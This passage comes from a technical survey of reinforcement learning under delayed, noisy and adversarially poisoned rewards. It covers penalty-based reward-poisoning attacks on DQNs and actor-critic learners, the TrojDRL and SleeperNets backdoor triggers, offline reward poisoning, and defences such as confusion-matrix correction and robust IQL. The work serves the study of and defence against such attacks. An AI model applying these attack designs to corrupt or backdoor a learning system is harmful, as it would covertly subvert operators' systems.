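Adding recent actions to the state has the drawback of greatly increasing the number of states. With four actions and a delay of eight steps, each original state becomes 4⁸ = 65,536 states. In Pong, recent actions might not be enough, because they don't show where the ball was when the point ended. The learner would probably need the recent screens too.

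A learner that knows the delay can correct the pairing directly and keep the original states. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* describes one such method, dSARSA, which credits each reward to the action that was actually in effect, and reports that it performed well in its authors' experiments. In *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) prove that delayed actions and delayed observations allow exactly the same policies if both start from the same information. In their experiments, however, standard methods had more difficulty learning with delayed actions, partly because they credited the wrong action, the error dSARSA is meant to avoid.

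A similar problem arises when a single reward covers several steps. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) shows that an ordinary Q-function can then settle on wrong values even if all the data comes from the current policy. A replay buffer adds error because older policies may have reached the same state through different actions. The paper's method instead estimates the value of the whole sequence of states and actions since the last reward. With enough varied data, the correct values are then the only fixed point. The method did better than the ordinary one on many of the simulated control tasks tested, which gave rewards every 15 to 20 steps.

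### Learning when the delay is unknown

The latest work on unknown delays includes an experiment with a DQN. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* (Wu, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that divide bandwidth and computing power among mobile-phone users. A decision affects the network's measurements only after a varying delay. The method predicts the current delay from recent ones, moves each reward back by that number of steps and stores the corrected record in the replay buffer.

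They tested the method on a DQN and two actor-critic learners, using delays modelled on measurements from a real test network. All three learned more steadily with the correction, which reduced the number of users with slow connections by up to 25% and improved resource efficiency by 12%. Without it, the learners converged slowly or erratically but, unlike on Atari, did not fail completely, so the harm from a delay depends on the task.

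The algorithm stores the true delay at each step to train its predictor, but a system with this information could match each reward exactly to the step that produced it. An attacker could also choose delays that cannot be predicted from past ones.

Campbell, Givigi and Schwartz (2016), in *Multiple Model Q-Learning for Stochastic Asynchronous Rewards*, assumed that delays follow a Poisson distribution with an unknown average. Their learner keeps a separate set of Q-values for each possible average, updates all of them when a reward arrives, and acts on the set that contains the highest value. They proved that this method converges. Campbell's thesis, *Multiple Model Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Poissonian Time Delays*, reports that a learner of this kind outperformed ordinary Q-learning in two simulators and on a real robot, even though rewards could arrive out of order or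 overlap. The convergence proof relies on the delays being Poisson, and an attacker has no reason to follow that distribution.

Another approach is to repeat actions. In the first example, taking each action ten times in a row limited the damage. In bandit problems, a learner can repeat one option for so long that almost every reward arriving must belong to it. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2023) adapts this idea to MDPs. The learner sees the total reward arriving from past visits to each state but not which action earned it, so in each state it takes the same action for a whole phase of training before it may switch.

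The total reward lost because of the delay is then at most proportional to d(SA)³, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and d is at most the longest delay. Apart from logarithmic factors, this loss does not grow with the length of training, but it can be large. With 10 states, 2 actions and a delay of eight steps, d(SA)³ is 64,000, in a task where no action earns a reward of more than 1.

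The method depends on knowing which state each reward came from. In the Atari attacks, the learner received a single number that didn't identify the state or action that had earned it. Mondal and Aggarwal call this fully anonymous case "notoriously difficult to analyze", because a learner in an MDP cannot stay in one state and repeat the same action until its rewards have arrived.

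## Experiments that poison the rewards of deep Q-networks

In one experiment, a DQN learned well even though 30% of its rewards were wrong, with errors equally common for all actions. In another, an attacker falsified only 2% of the rewards, in a way that depended on which action the agent took, and made the agent follow an arbitrary policy almost all the time.

Most of these experiments use small control tasks. In CartPole, the most common one, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, the cart goes too far or the episode reaches its maximum length.

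### Random errors in CartPole

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) trained a DQN on CartPole for 10,000 steps and changed rewards from 1 to −1 at random, each with a fixed probability. The scores below are averages over three training runs, and the highest possible score is 200.

| Rewards flipped | Average recorded reward | No defence | Averaging | Correction |
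|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 187.2 | 181.9 | 200.0 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 173.4 | 182.7 | 186.7 |
| 70% | −0.4 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 189.3 |

With 30% of the rewards flipped, the average recorded reward is still positive, so the agent gains by keeping the pole up. With 70% flipped, each extra step earns an average recorded reward of −0.4, so the best policy is to drop the pole as soon as possible. The DQN without a defence lasted about 17 steps.

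The same reasoning applies to any task with rewards of 1 and −1 in which each reward has the same probability e of flipping. The average recorded reward is (1 − 2e) times the true one. If e is below 0.5, the best policy stays the same, but the differences in value between actions shrink, so the learner needs more data to detect them. At e = 0.3, they are 40% of their true size. This fits the earlier test by Han and colleagues, in which flipping 5% of the signs only delayed learning.

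The averaging method in the table replaces each reward with an average of recorded rewards, a common remedy for noise. It can't help at 70% because the average then has the wrong sign.

### Correcting rewards with a confusion matrix

The correction that Wang and colleagues propose changes the recorded rewards so that their average is right again. It uses a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true reward appears in the records as each possible value. With two reward levels, r₊ and r₋, let e₊ be the probability that a true r₊ appears as r₋, and e₋ the probability of the opposite error. The learner then replaces each recorded reward with

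$$\hat r=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(1-e_-)\,r_+-e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-}&\text{if the record contains } r_+\\[3mm]\dfrac{(1-e_+)\,r_--e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-}&\text{if the record contains } r_-\end{cases}$$

In CartPole with 70% of the rewards flipped, e₊ is 0.7 and e₋ is 0, because no true reward is −1. The learner replaces each recorded 1 with 1.7/0.3 ≈ 5.67 and leaves each −1 unchanged. The corrected rewards average 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 ≈ 1, which is the true reward. With more than two reward levels, the learner multiplies the list of levels by the inverse of the matrix.

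Wang and colleagues proved that tabular Q-learning with these corrected rewards converges to the correct Q-values, but the corrected rewards are noisier. In the example, the true reward never varies, while the corrected one has a standard deviation of about 3. Their guarantee requires up to 1/det(C)² times as many samples as learning from true rewards, where det(C) is the determinant of the confusion matrix. If rewards flip equally often in both directions, this factor is 6.25 at a 30% flip rate and 100 at 45%. At 50%, the matrix has no inverse, so the correction is impossible.

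The learner usually has to estimate the matrix. For every state and action, it takes the most common recorded reward as the true one, then counts how often the other recorded rewards differ from it. This works only if the true reward for a given state and action is always the same. CartPole's states are continuous, so Wang and colleagues grouped them into 80 cells to make these counts.

The corrected score of 189.3 with 70% of rewards flipped is puzzling, because the learner was supposed to have estimated the matrix by majority vote. At that rate, the most common recorded reward is −1, so the vote should choose the wrong value almost everywhere. It is impossible to tell from the recorded rewards alone whether a true reward of 1 was flipped 70% of the time or a true reward of −1 was flipped 30% of the time. The learner presumably had other information, such as that most of its rewards were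 false. The DQN scored 185.8 when given the correct matrix.

### Random penalties and penalties for chosen actions

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward-poisoning attacks on duelling and double duelling DQNs. Their attacker sees each state, action and reward as it occurs, but does not know the learning algorithm, the network's weights or how the environment works. They used CartPole and three other tasks: landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), driving a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar) and swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot).

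The attacker could falsify between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps, depending on the experiment. The table gives the other limits. Its last column gives the difference in average reward per step between the best and worst policies, as a scale for judging the size of the attacker's changes.

| Task | Training steps | Change per false reward | Total change per episode | Range of average reward |
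|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 80,000 | 5 | 500 | 1 |
| LunarLander | 120,000 | 4 | 800 | 1.2 |
| MountainCar | 80,000 | 2.5 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Acrobot | 80,000 | 4 | 500 | 0.8 |

These are large changes. Xu and colleagues intended to keep the total change per episode below the difference between the best and worst scores, which is 100 in MountainCar and 400 in Acrobot, but their limits for these two environments exceed it.

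They compared three attacks:

- **Random timing:** the attacker changes rewards by a fixed amount at random steps, whatever the agent does.
- **Action evasion:** the attacker picks one action at random for each state and penalises the agent whenever it takes that action.
- **Action inducing:** the attacker picks one action at random for each state and penalises the agent whenever it takes any other.

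In CartPole, which has only two actions, the second and third attacks are the same, since penalising one action is the same as sparing the other.

Corrupting rewards at random times was usually the weakest attack and often barely affected the agent's performance. The attacker's limited budget explains much of this. MountainCar gives −1 per step until the car escapes, so adding 2.5 to a random 20% of rewards raises the average to −0.5, and the agent should still escape as quickly as it can. In Acrobot, corrupting the same share of rewards raises the average from −1 to −0.2, which also leaves the best policy unchanged. In CartPole, subtracting 5 from a random 20% of rewards lowers the average to 0, the point at which keeping the pole up stops being worthwhile.

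The two attacks that penalised chosen actions usually worked with the same limits. Action inducing was more effective against the duelling DQN in MountainCar. Both attacks failed against the duelling DQN in LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that this learner may not have found a nearly optimal policy efficiently, as they had assumed it would. The attacker's changes in LunarLander were also the smallest relative to the range of average rewards, which may have contributed.

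All these results probably understate the damage. Xu and colleagues tested the agent after every stage of training, recorded its best score in each run and averaged those scores over ten runs. An agent that played well briefly and then collapsed would therefore count as having resisted the attack.

### Why a few false rewards are enough

An attacker who penalises an action every time the agent takes it must falsify many rewards at first, but few once the agent has learned to avoid that action. Suppose an agent in MountainCar, which has three actions, explores at random 10% of the time. Once it has learned to avoid a penalised action, it takes that action on only 3.3% of steps. If the attacker penalises two of the three actions, the agent takes one of them on 6.7% of steps.

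Xu and colleagues turned this into a bound. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − p, the learner departs from the best policy for the false rewards on at most a fraction δ of the training steps. The expected share of false rewards is then at most

$$(1-p)\,\delta+p$$

With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, this is about 6%. In MountainCar, they confirmed that the agents rarely took penalised actions after the first few stages of training.

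An attacker can falsify every record of one action in a given state while changing only a small share of all records. If the attacker subtracts 5 whenever the agent pushes left in a certain CartPole state, the average recorded reward for that action in that state falls from 1 to −4, and there are no true records to raise it. Spreading the same number of penalties over all actions would instead lower their averages equally.

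The penalty must still be large enough to change the best policy. In tests without a limit on the number of false rewards, small penalties had little effect, and larger ones did more harm until further increases made little difference. One would expect this pattern from the tabular thresholds. Action evasion usually did more damage when the attacker penalised the choices of a skilled policy instead of random actions, but the attacker then needs access to such a policy before training starts.

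Timing also matters. In tests on actor-critic learners, Xu and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward until they had used up a budget of 1% of the training steps. This attack would make the worst policy look best if it continued throughout training. But the budget ran out near the start, and the attack did about as little harm as one with random timing.

### Teaching a DQN a chosen policy

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same idea to make a learner follow a target policy. Their attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent departs from that policy and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They call the attack adaptive, although it does not use the learner's Q-values. The attacker again knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment.

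The experiments used randomly generated, moderately good and expert policies as targets. A good policy can still be a harmful target if it includes a specific behaviour the operator does not want. The table shows how often the agent departed from the target with a penalty of 5, as a share of all training steps.

| Task and learner | Target | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double duelling DQN | Random | 68% | 2% |
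| Acrobot, double duelling DQN | Medium | 36% | 8% |
| Acrobot, double duelling DQN | Expert | 33% | 9% |
| CartPole, duelling DQN | Random | 53% | 11% |
| CartPole, duelling DQN | Medium | 41% | 23% |
| CartPole, duelling DQN | Expert | 44% | 24% |

The last column also gives the share of rewards that the attacker falsified, because each departure triggers one penalty. This share was small in Acrobot but reached nearly a quarter in CartPole, so the attack can require many changes. The CartPole results varied considerably between runs. Random targets were the easiest to teach in both tasks, perhaps because some random policies choose the same action in most states, though Xu and Singh did not test that explanation.

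Another experiment gave the attacker a budget for the total change to the rewards. A double duelling DQN trained on MountainCar for 240,000 steps, and the attacker could change each reward by at most 3. The largest budget was 0.3 per training step, enough for 24,000 changes of that size. Xu and Singh compared their attack, which only penalised non-target actions, with one that also rewarded every target action. The second attack changed the reward at every step, so it used up its budget in the first tenth of training. The learner then began to recover much sooner than it did from the penalties alone.

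The penalties kept affecting the agent after the budget ran out because of the hot stove effect described earlier. Any false penalties still in the replay buffer would delay recovery further. Late in training, the agent started to depart from the target more often, but still less often than an agent that had never been attacked.

### An attacker who reads the network's weights

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack on a DQN in which the attacker had much more information. They first trained the DQN on true rewards until it could balance the CartPole pole for 200 steps, the maximum. Training then continued while the attacker changed the rewards. The attacker was a deep reinforcement learning program that had access to the DQN's internal state and was trained to minimize the DQN's score. The baseline attack subtracted 1.1 from every reward.

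The learned attack lowered the DQN's score much faster than the baseline, but the baseline was also harmful. It changed each reward of 1 to −0.1, which makes dropping the pole the best policy. Subtracting 0.9 instead would have left the reward positive and the best policy unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the learner's state can speed up an attack, but not that this knowledge is necessary for an attack to succeed.

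To keep the attacker's input small, Zhang and colleagues froze all of the DQN's layers except the last. The Q-values were weighted sums of fixed features, and the false rewards could change only those weights. A DQN with no frozen layers can also change its features, which might help it recover or might spread the damage to more states, but the experiment didn't test this.

### False rewards in a radio controller

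Two studies from 2026 test attacks on a learner that controls radio transmissions. Both use soft actor-critic, an actor-critic method with two Q-networks, so they offer only indirect evidence about DQNs.

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) studies reward poisoning in a controller that directs signals through a panel of small reflecting elements. The controller's reward is the users' data rate. The attacker waits until the controller is performing well, then reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a number below 1. Raising the performance threshold that triggers the attack made it less harmful, because the attacker acted less often. With a threshold of 1.8, shrinking the rewards did more damage than reversing them.

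The attacker's timing also matters in *When Critics Disagree* (2026). The attacker lowers rewards when the learner's two Q-networks disagree about the value of an action. This attack did more harm than one triggered by exploration, which mostly struck early in training.

Tashman and Cherkaoui also tested a defence. The learner first collects ten clean rewards, then clips every later reward to between −2 and 2 and discards any transition whose reward is too many standard deviations from the average of the rewards it has accepted. Over ten runs, the defence kept the data rate higher and steadier when the attacker reversed rewards.

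Reversed rewards are easier to catch than slightly reduced ones, though. Suppose clean rewards average 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the filter accepts rewards within two standard deviations of the average. It would reject a reversed reward of −1.8, but if the attacker multiplied a reward of 1.8 by 0.8, the filter would accept the result, because 1.44 is above the cutoff of 1.4. Accepting such rewards would also lower the running average, so even smaller ones would pass later.

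The filter would work well on some DQN tasks and badly on others. In CartPole, every true reward is 1, so it would immediately flag the −4 that a penalty of 5 produces. The attacks by Xu and colleagues succeeded partly because the learner accepted rewards that the task could never give. But like a trimmed mean, the filter would also discard rare true rewards. In a game that gives a reward of 1 on one step in a hundred and 0 otherwise, the true 1 is about ten standard deviations from the average. An attacker could also exploit the filter by penalising an action every time it is taken. This could make the learner delete every record of that action, so the network would have to extrapolate its Q-value from other transitions.

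### When a DQN tolerates false rewards

The experiments suggest that a DQN can tolerate many false rewards if the same policy remains best on average and the learner has enough data to detect the smaller differences between actions. It is much more vulnerable when the errors favour some actions over others. The share of false rewards is a poor guide to the harm they do, since 30% did little harm in one CartPole test while 11% was enough to teach a random policy in another.

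The confusion-matrix correction assumes that the chance of a false reward depends only on the true reward, so it works for the first kind of error but not the second. Suppose a task has 100 equally common states, with a reward of 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one, and an attacker reverses every reward in one state. The records for each state and action all agree, so the majority vote finds no errors and the correction changes nothing. Even if the correction used the true overall error rate of 1%, it would only multiply every reward by 1.02, and the wrong action in the attacked state would still look best.

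Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a separate matrix for each state when error rates differ between states. That would work if the learner knew the matrices, but it cannot estimate them by majority vote in a state where most of the rewards are false. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. Its model also makes the probability of each error depend on the true reward, not on the state or action.

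An attacker who responds to the learner creates a further problem, because the error rate changes during training. Wang and colleagues tested changing error rates in a small tabular task. Their learner, which estimated the matrix from recent rewards only, adapted to three changes over 70,000 steps. An attacker who falsifies rewards only while a certain action ranks highest could change the error rate much more often. The learner would then correct new rewards using an error rate from before the attacker's last switch.

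## Whether methods other than Q-learning resist poisoning better

A DQN bootstraps, meaning it trains on its own value estimates. Methods that don't bootstrap are safer against some kinds of corruption, especially false next states. It is much less clear that they are safer against false rewards, because any learner that is good at solving tasks will learn the wrong task if the rewards consistently describe it.

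### One-step targets, n-step targets and complete returns

The usual DQN target is called one-step because it contains one recorded reward before the learner's estimate. An n-step target contains n recorded rewards before the estimate. A complete return adds up all the recorded rewards to the end of the episode, so it involves no bootstrapping.

The four-state chain used earlier shows the difference, again with true rewards of 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. One episode contains a false reward of 10 on the step from s4, and every later episode is clean. The learner updates each entry once at the end of an episode, using the values from before that episode. The table shows the error at s1, the state furthest from the false reward.

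| After | One-step | Two-step | Complete return |
|---|---|---|---|
| False episode | 0 | 0 | 3.65 |
| 1 clean episode | 0 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 2 clean episodes | 0 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 3 clean episodes | 0.46 | 1.37 | 0.46 |
| 5 clean episodes | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 10 clean episodes | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

With complete returns, the error reaches every earlier state at once, and each clean episode then halves it. With one-step targets, the error takes three more episodes to reach s1 and peaks at a lower value, but after ten clean episodes it is 120 times as large there as with complete returns.

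The errors at s1 add up to 7.29 over all episodes in every column, so in this chain bootstrapping changes when the error occurs but not its total. Whether the timing matters depends on the action gap. Suppose s1 had a second action worth slightly more than continuing along the chain, and the training records stayed the same. If the gap were 2, complete returns would rank the actions wrongly after the false episode, and one-step targets never would. If the gap were 0.5, the ranking would be wrong after three of the episodes with complete returns and after six with one-step targets.

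Bootstrapping also carries errors between episodes. Suppose states A and B both lead to s4, half of all episodes pass through each, and the attacker adds the false 10 only in episodes that pass through A. A one-step learner keeps a single value for s4, which averages 5, so it values the steps from A and B at 4.5 each. A learner that uses complete returns values the step from A at 9 and correctly values the step from B at 0. Bootstrapping therefore halves the error at A but creates one at B, although no episode through B contained a false reward.

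These totals are equal only because the values are stored in a table and each state has one action. With several actions, the maximum in a DQN's target passes on overestimates more readily than underestimates, while computing a complete return involves no maximum. With shared weights, bootstrapping can make an error grow without limit, as in the two-state example, but complete returns stay fixed as the learner's estimates change. A complete return also never uses the value of s′, so a false next state that could move a one-step target by 198 would leave the complete return unchanged.

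A DQN can't simply switch to complete returns, however, because its replay buffer holds episodes from older policies. The returns from those episodes measure how well the older policies did.

### Why a competent learner solves the false task

Xu and colleagues, whose penalty attacks on DQNs the previous section described, give an argument that applies to all these methods because it does not depend on how the learner estimates values. If each false reward depends only on the state and action, the poisoned records look exactly like honest records from a different MDP. A learner that can find a nearly optimal policy in any fixed MDP will therefore find one for the false MDP too. A learner that resisted the attack would also fail in a real environment with those rewards, unless it had other information, such as the range of possible rewards.

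The attacks also worked on other methods. Xu and colleagues attacked soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, another actor-critic method with two Q-networks, in Hopper, a task where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop forward. The table gives each run's best score, averaged over ten runs, when the attacker could falsify 1% or 2% of the training steps.

| Attack | SAC, 1% | SAC, 2% | TD3, 1% | TD3, 2% |
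|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,496 | 3,496 | 3,502 | 3,502 |
| Random timing | 3,355 | 3,492 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| Action evasion | 2,220 | 55 | 159 | 23 |
| Action inducing | 2,224 | 2,901 | 963 | 1,501 |

Each false reward could differ from the true one by up to 25, about six times the difference in average reward per step between the best and worst policies. Action inducing did less harm at 2% than at 1%, probably because results varied widely between runs. The results show that a separate policy network does not protect against poisoning, but SAC and TD3 both use bootstrapped targets, so learning without such targets was not tested.

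PPO offers a somewhat better test. It usually judges actions from long stretches of recorded rewards, with learned values as a baseline, so it relies less on bootstrapping. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, PPO earned an average reward of 30.1 per episode over 600 training episodes. The average fell to 14.8 when the attacker penalised randomly chosen actions, and to −2.2 when the attacker penalised the actions of an expert policy. These attacks were also strong, since they could change rewards by a root-mean-square average of 1 per step, while the best and worst policies differ by only 0.12 per step. Xu and colleagues did not run a Q-learning method under the same limits.

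Policy-gradient methods can have their own defences. According to Xu and colleagues, *Robust Policy Gradient Against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee for a simplified setting with finitely many actions and Q-values that are linear in known features. Its experiments with neural networks used the sign-reversing attack, which did little harm on a small budget in the previous section. Xu and colleagues warn that a method can look robust if researchers test it only against weak attacks.

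### Hidden triggers in an actor-critic method

A hidden trigger can work with very little poisoned data, even against an actor-critic method. In *TrojDRL* (2019), the attacker stamped a small patch on the corner of the screen in 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, across several Atari games. When the patch was there, the agent was rewarded for taking the attacker's chosen action and penalised for any other.

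In Breakout, agents trained this way lost a life after an average of 26 consecutive screens with the patch, even though the attacker had changed only states and rewards. A normally trained agent lasted 723 screens with the patch. Without the patch, the poisoned agents lasted 621 screens and the normal agent lasted 613, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

The 0.025% figure is for an attack that uses a patch, which appears only when the attacker adds it. Every record of a screen with the patch is therefore poisoned, and there are no true records to outweigh. Changing what the agent does on ordinary screens would be harder, because the attacker would have to outweigh the true records of those screens.

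Rathbun, Amato and Oprea showed in *SleeperNets* (2024) that a fixed bonus for the attacker's target action doesn't always work. In one of their examples, it fails once γ exceeds 0.5, because the rewards that follow another action are worth more than the bonus. Their attack subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the reward whenever the trigger is present, so only the immediate bonus affects the choice. It also adjusts the reward one step earlier, so the values of earlier states don't change. They proved that every optimal policy for the resulting task takes the target action whenever it sees the trigger and behaves optimally otherwise. A learner that finds an optimal policy therefore learns the hidden behaviour, whether or not it bootstraps. In practice, the attacker has to estimate the values from completed episodes.

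### Corrupted offline data

Offline experiments allow a fairer comparison because every learner can train on the same corrupted records. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on three simulated robots after corrupting one field in 30% of the records with random noise. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each robot, where 100 is an expert's score.

| False field | Imitation | EDAC | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL | Decision transformer |
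|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 51.1 |
| Action | 25.7 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 20.7 |
| Reward | 23.8 | 15.2 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 60.9 |
| Next state | 23.8 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 51.1 |

Imitation copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards, so false rewards can't affect it. EDAC and CQL bootstrap, and give low values to actions that the data does not cover. Robust IQL is the improved version of IQL, described earlier, that uses the Huber loss. A decision transformer, which does not bootstrap, is a sequence model like those used for text. It predicts the next action from recent states and actions, and from the total reward still to come in the episode.

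With false rewards, ordinary IQL and the decision transformer scored almost the same. The four bootstrapping methods scored from 15.2 to 70.5, so something other than bootstrapping must explain most of the differences. Bootstrapping matters more with false next states, where all three unmodified bootstrapping methods did badly. The decision transformer avoided that weakness but did worst with false actions, probably because the recorded actions are the labels it learns to predict. It scored the same with false states as with false next states because it stores each episode as one sequence, in which every state appears only once.

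A false reward changes the decision transformer's reward total at every earlier step of the episode, as it would a complete return. But random errors largely cancel in such totals. The false rewards here were random numbers between −30 and 30. In a 1,000-step episode, 300 of them would produce an error with a standard deviation of about 300, while the best Hopper policies collect about 4,000. An attacker who set all 300 to 30 would add 9,000 to the total.

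### Why robust IQL holds up

False next states produced extreme targets, which especially harmed ordinary IQL, a method that trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate. Using the lower estimate kept pulling later targets down until the values collapsed, and a single Q-network did better.

Robust IQL trains three or five Q-networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates. For example, if five networks estimate 10, 12, 13, 14 and 40, the 0.25 quantile is 12, while the mean is 17.8. The estimates tend to vary more for corrupted records, so using a low quantile lowers the values of those records more than others. IQL learns its policy by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those that seem better, so the corrupted records then have less influence on the policy.

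How a method chooses actions may matter more than bootstrapping. Yang and colleagues kept IQL's value learning but trained the policy to maximise the Q-value directly, much as a DQN picks the highest-valued action. On data with several corrupted fields, this variant's score fell to nearly zero, below plain imitation's. But the variant might also do badly on clean data, because an offline learner that freely maximises Q-values can choose actions that the data never tested. A comparison on clean data would show how much of the fall came from the corruption.

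Yang and colleagues also proved that the loss from corruption is at most proportional to the square root of the average corruption per record, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)². However, the proof assumes that IQL has already learned the correct state values, so it doesn't cover how errors spread through bootstrapped targets.

### Decision transformers and the amount of data

Bootstrapping methods do worse when data is scarce. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the same three robots with all the data and with only 10% of the episodes. They also built a robust decision transformer. The averages below again come from their scores for each robot, with 30% of records corrupted at random.

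| False field | Data used | Robust IQL | Decision transformer | Robust decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 10% | 9.7 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| State | All | 22.7 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Action | 10% | 12.8 | 19.3 | 29.5 |
| Action | All | 57.8 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
| Reward | 10% | 18.6 | 24.2 | 31.5 |
| Reward | All | 60.4 | 52.3 | 59.0 |

With 10% of the data, both transformers beat robust IQL on every type of corruption. With all the data, robust IQL had the highest average for false actions and false rewards, though its lead over the robust transformer was small.

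The robust transformer has three additions. It randomly drops parts of its internal representation during training, which makes it less dependent on any one input. It weights each record by exp(−βδ²), where δ is the prediction error, so records with large errors count less. With β = 1, an error of 1 cuts the weight to 37% of its full value, and an error of 3 cuts it to about 0.01%. Halfway through training, it starts replacing actions or rewards that differ sharply from its predictions.

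The last two additions work best against errors that are hard to predict. If an attacker always rewards the same wrong action, the model can learn to predict the false reward, and those records then keep nearly their full weight.

Even with clean data, decision transformers also have limits on tasks that require combining parts of different episodes. In Yang and colleagues' maze tasks, where the only reward is at the goal, the decision transformer scored 0 under every type of corruption in three of the mazes, while Robust IQL scored between 12.5 and 64.6. These zeros suggest that the transformer may not have learned the three mazes at all. Bootstrapping helps in a maze because it can join the first half of one episode to the second half of another, but errors spread between episodes in the same way.

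### Deliberate attacks on offline rewards

The offline comparisons above used mild reward attacks. Both benchmarks included an "adversarial" test, which reversed the sign of a randomly chosen 30% of rewards. As in the CartPole tests, random reversals at this rate don't change which policy is best on average. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, IQL and the decision transformer again scored almost the same under this attack (57.8 and 56.8).

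Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that randomly reversing fewer than half of the rewards usually did little harm. They designed a more damaging attack that requires the data but no knowledge of the learner:

1. The attacker reverses all the rewards in a private copy of the data and trains on it, which gives a bad policy that the data supports.
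2. The attacker trains on the true rewards to find a good policy, penalises actions close to it in another private copy, and trains again to find a different good policy. Repeating this gives a set of good policies.
3. In the data that the victim will use, the attacker raises the rewards for actions close to the bad policy and lowers those for actions close to the good ones.

The attack worked in most tests, within limits on the largest single change and the total change. The attacked algorithms included CQL and IQL, which both bootstrap. A decision transformer would probably be vulnerable too, because the attack gives the highest recorded total rewards to episodes with bad actions, and an operator would set a high total reward as the model's target. Plain imitation would be unaffected, but it couldn't learn which recorded actions were better.

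### Differences that obscure the effect of bootstrapping

The same methods scored differently in the two offline benchmarks on the same three tasks. With false actions and all the data, the decision transformer scored 20.7 in one and 52.4 in the other. With false rewards, robust IQL scored 70.5 and 60.4, respectively. Training length may explain part of the difference for robust IQL. Yang and colleagues trained it for 3 million steps, while Xu, Yang and colleagues used 1 million and acknowledge that it may need longer on the full data.

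The decision transformer also has an advantage unrelated to its targets, because it sees the last 20 steps and can partly make up for one false state. When Xu, Yang and colleagues gave robust IQL's policy the same transformer architecture but kept its value networks, its overall performance improved considerably but still did not overtake the robust decision transformer's. Their method of corrupting states also affects the learners differently. A false state in a stored episode becomes s′ in one transition and s in the next, so it damages both the inputs and the targets of a bootstrapping learner.

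Another problem is that both methods were set up with knowledge of which field the attacker had changed, which a real operator would rarely have in advance. Yang and colleagues chose robust IQL's settings separately for each robot and type of corruption. The robust transformer used the same settings for all three robots, but it corrected only actions when the actions were corrupted and only rewards when the rewards were corrupted.

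Online comparisons are also hard to interpret because a DQN keeps reusing old records while PPO soon discards them, so the same number of false records influences each learner differently.

### An experiment that would isolate bootstrapping

A fair test would change only the number of recorded rewards in the target. One fixed policy would collect the data, and identical networks would learn from one-step, three-step, ten-step and complete-return targets. The bootstrapped targets would use the value of the next recorded action instead of the maximum over actions, so every version would have the same correct values on clean data. Each version would use the same rule for turning values into actions, the same number of updates, and settings chosen on clean data.

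The researchers would then train every version on the same poisoned records, with separate tests for random false rewards, consistent penalties for one action, false rewards in only a few episodes, and false next states. They would mainly measure how far each version's score fell from its score with clean data, and in what share of states its preferred action changed.

In theory, consistent penalties should shift the values equally at every target length, as they do in a table. If the one-step network did much worse than those with longer targets, the likely cause would be bootstrapping combined with shared weights. False next states should do less harm as the targets get longer. If they raise the estimated next-state value by a fixed average amount in an endless task with γ = 0.99, the total shift should be about ten times smaller with ten-step targets than with one-step targets. In tasks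 that end, using complete returns should remove this shift. Repeating the experiment with the maximum restored to the target would show how much it contributes to a DQN's vulnerability to poisoning.
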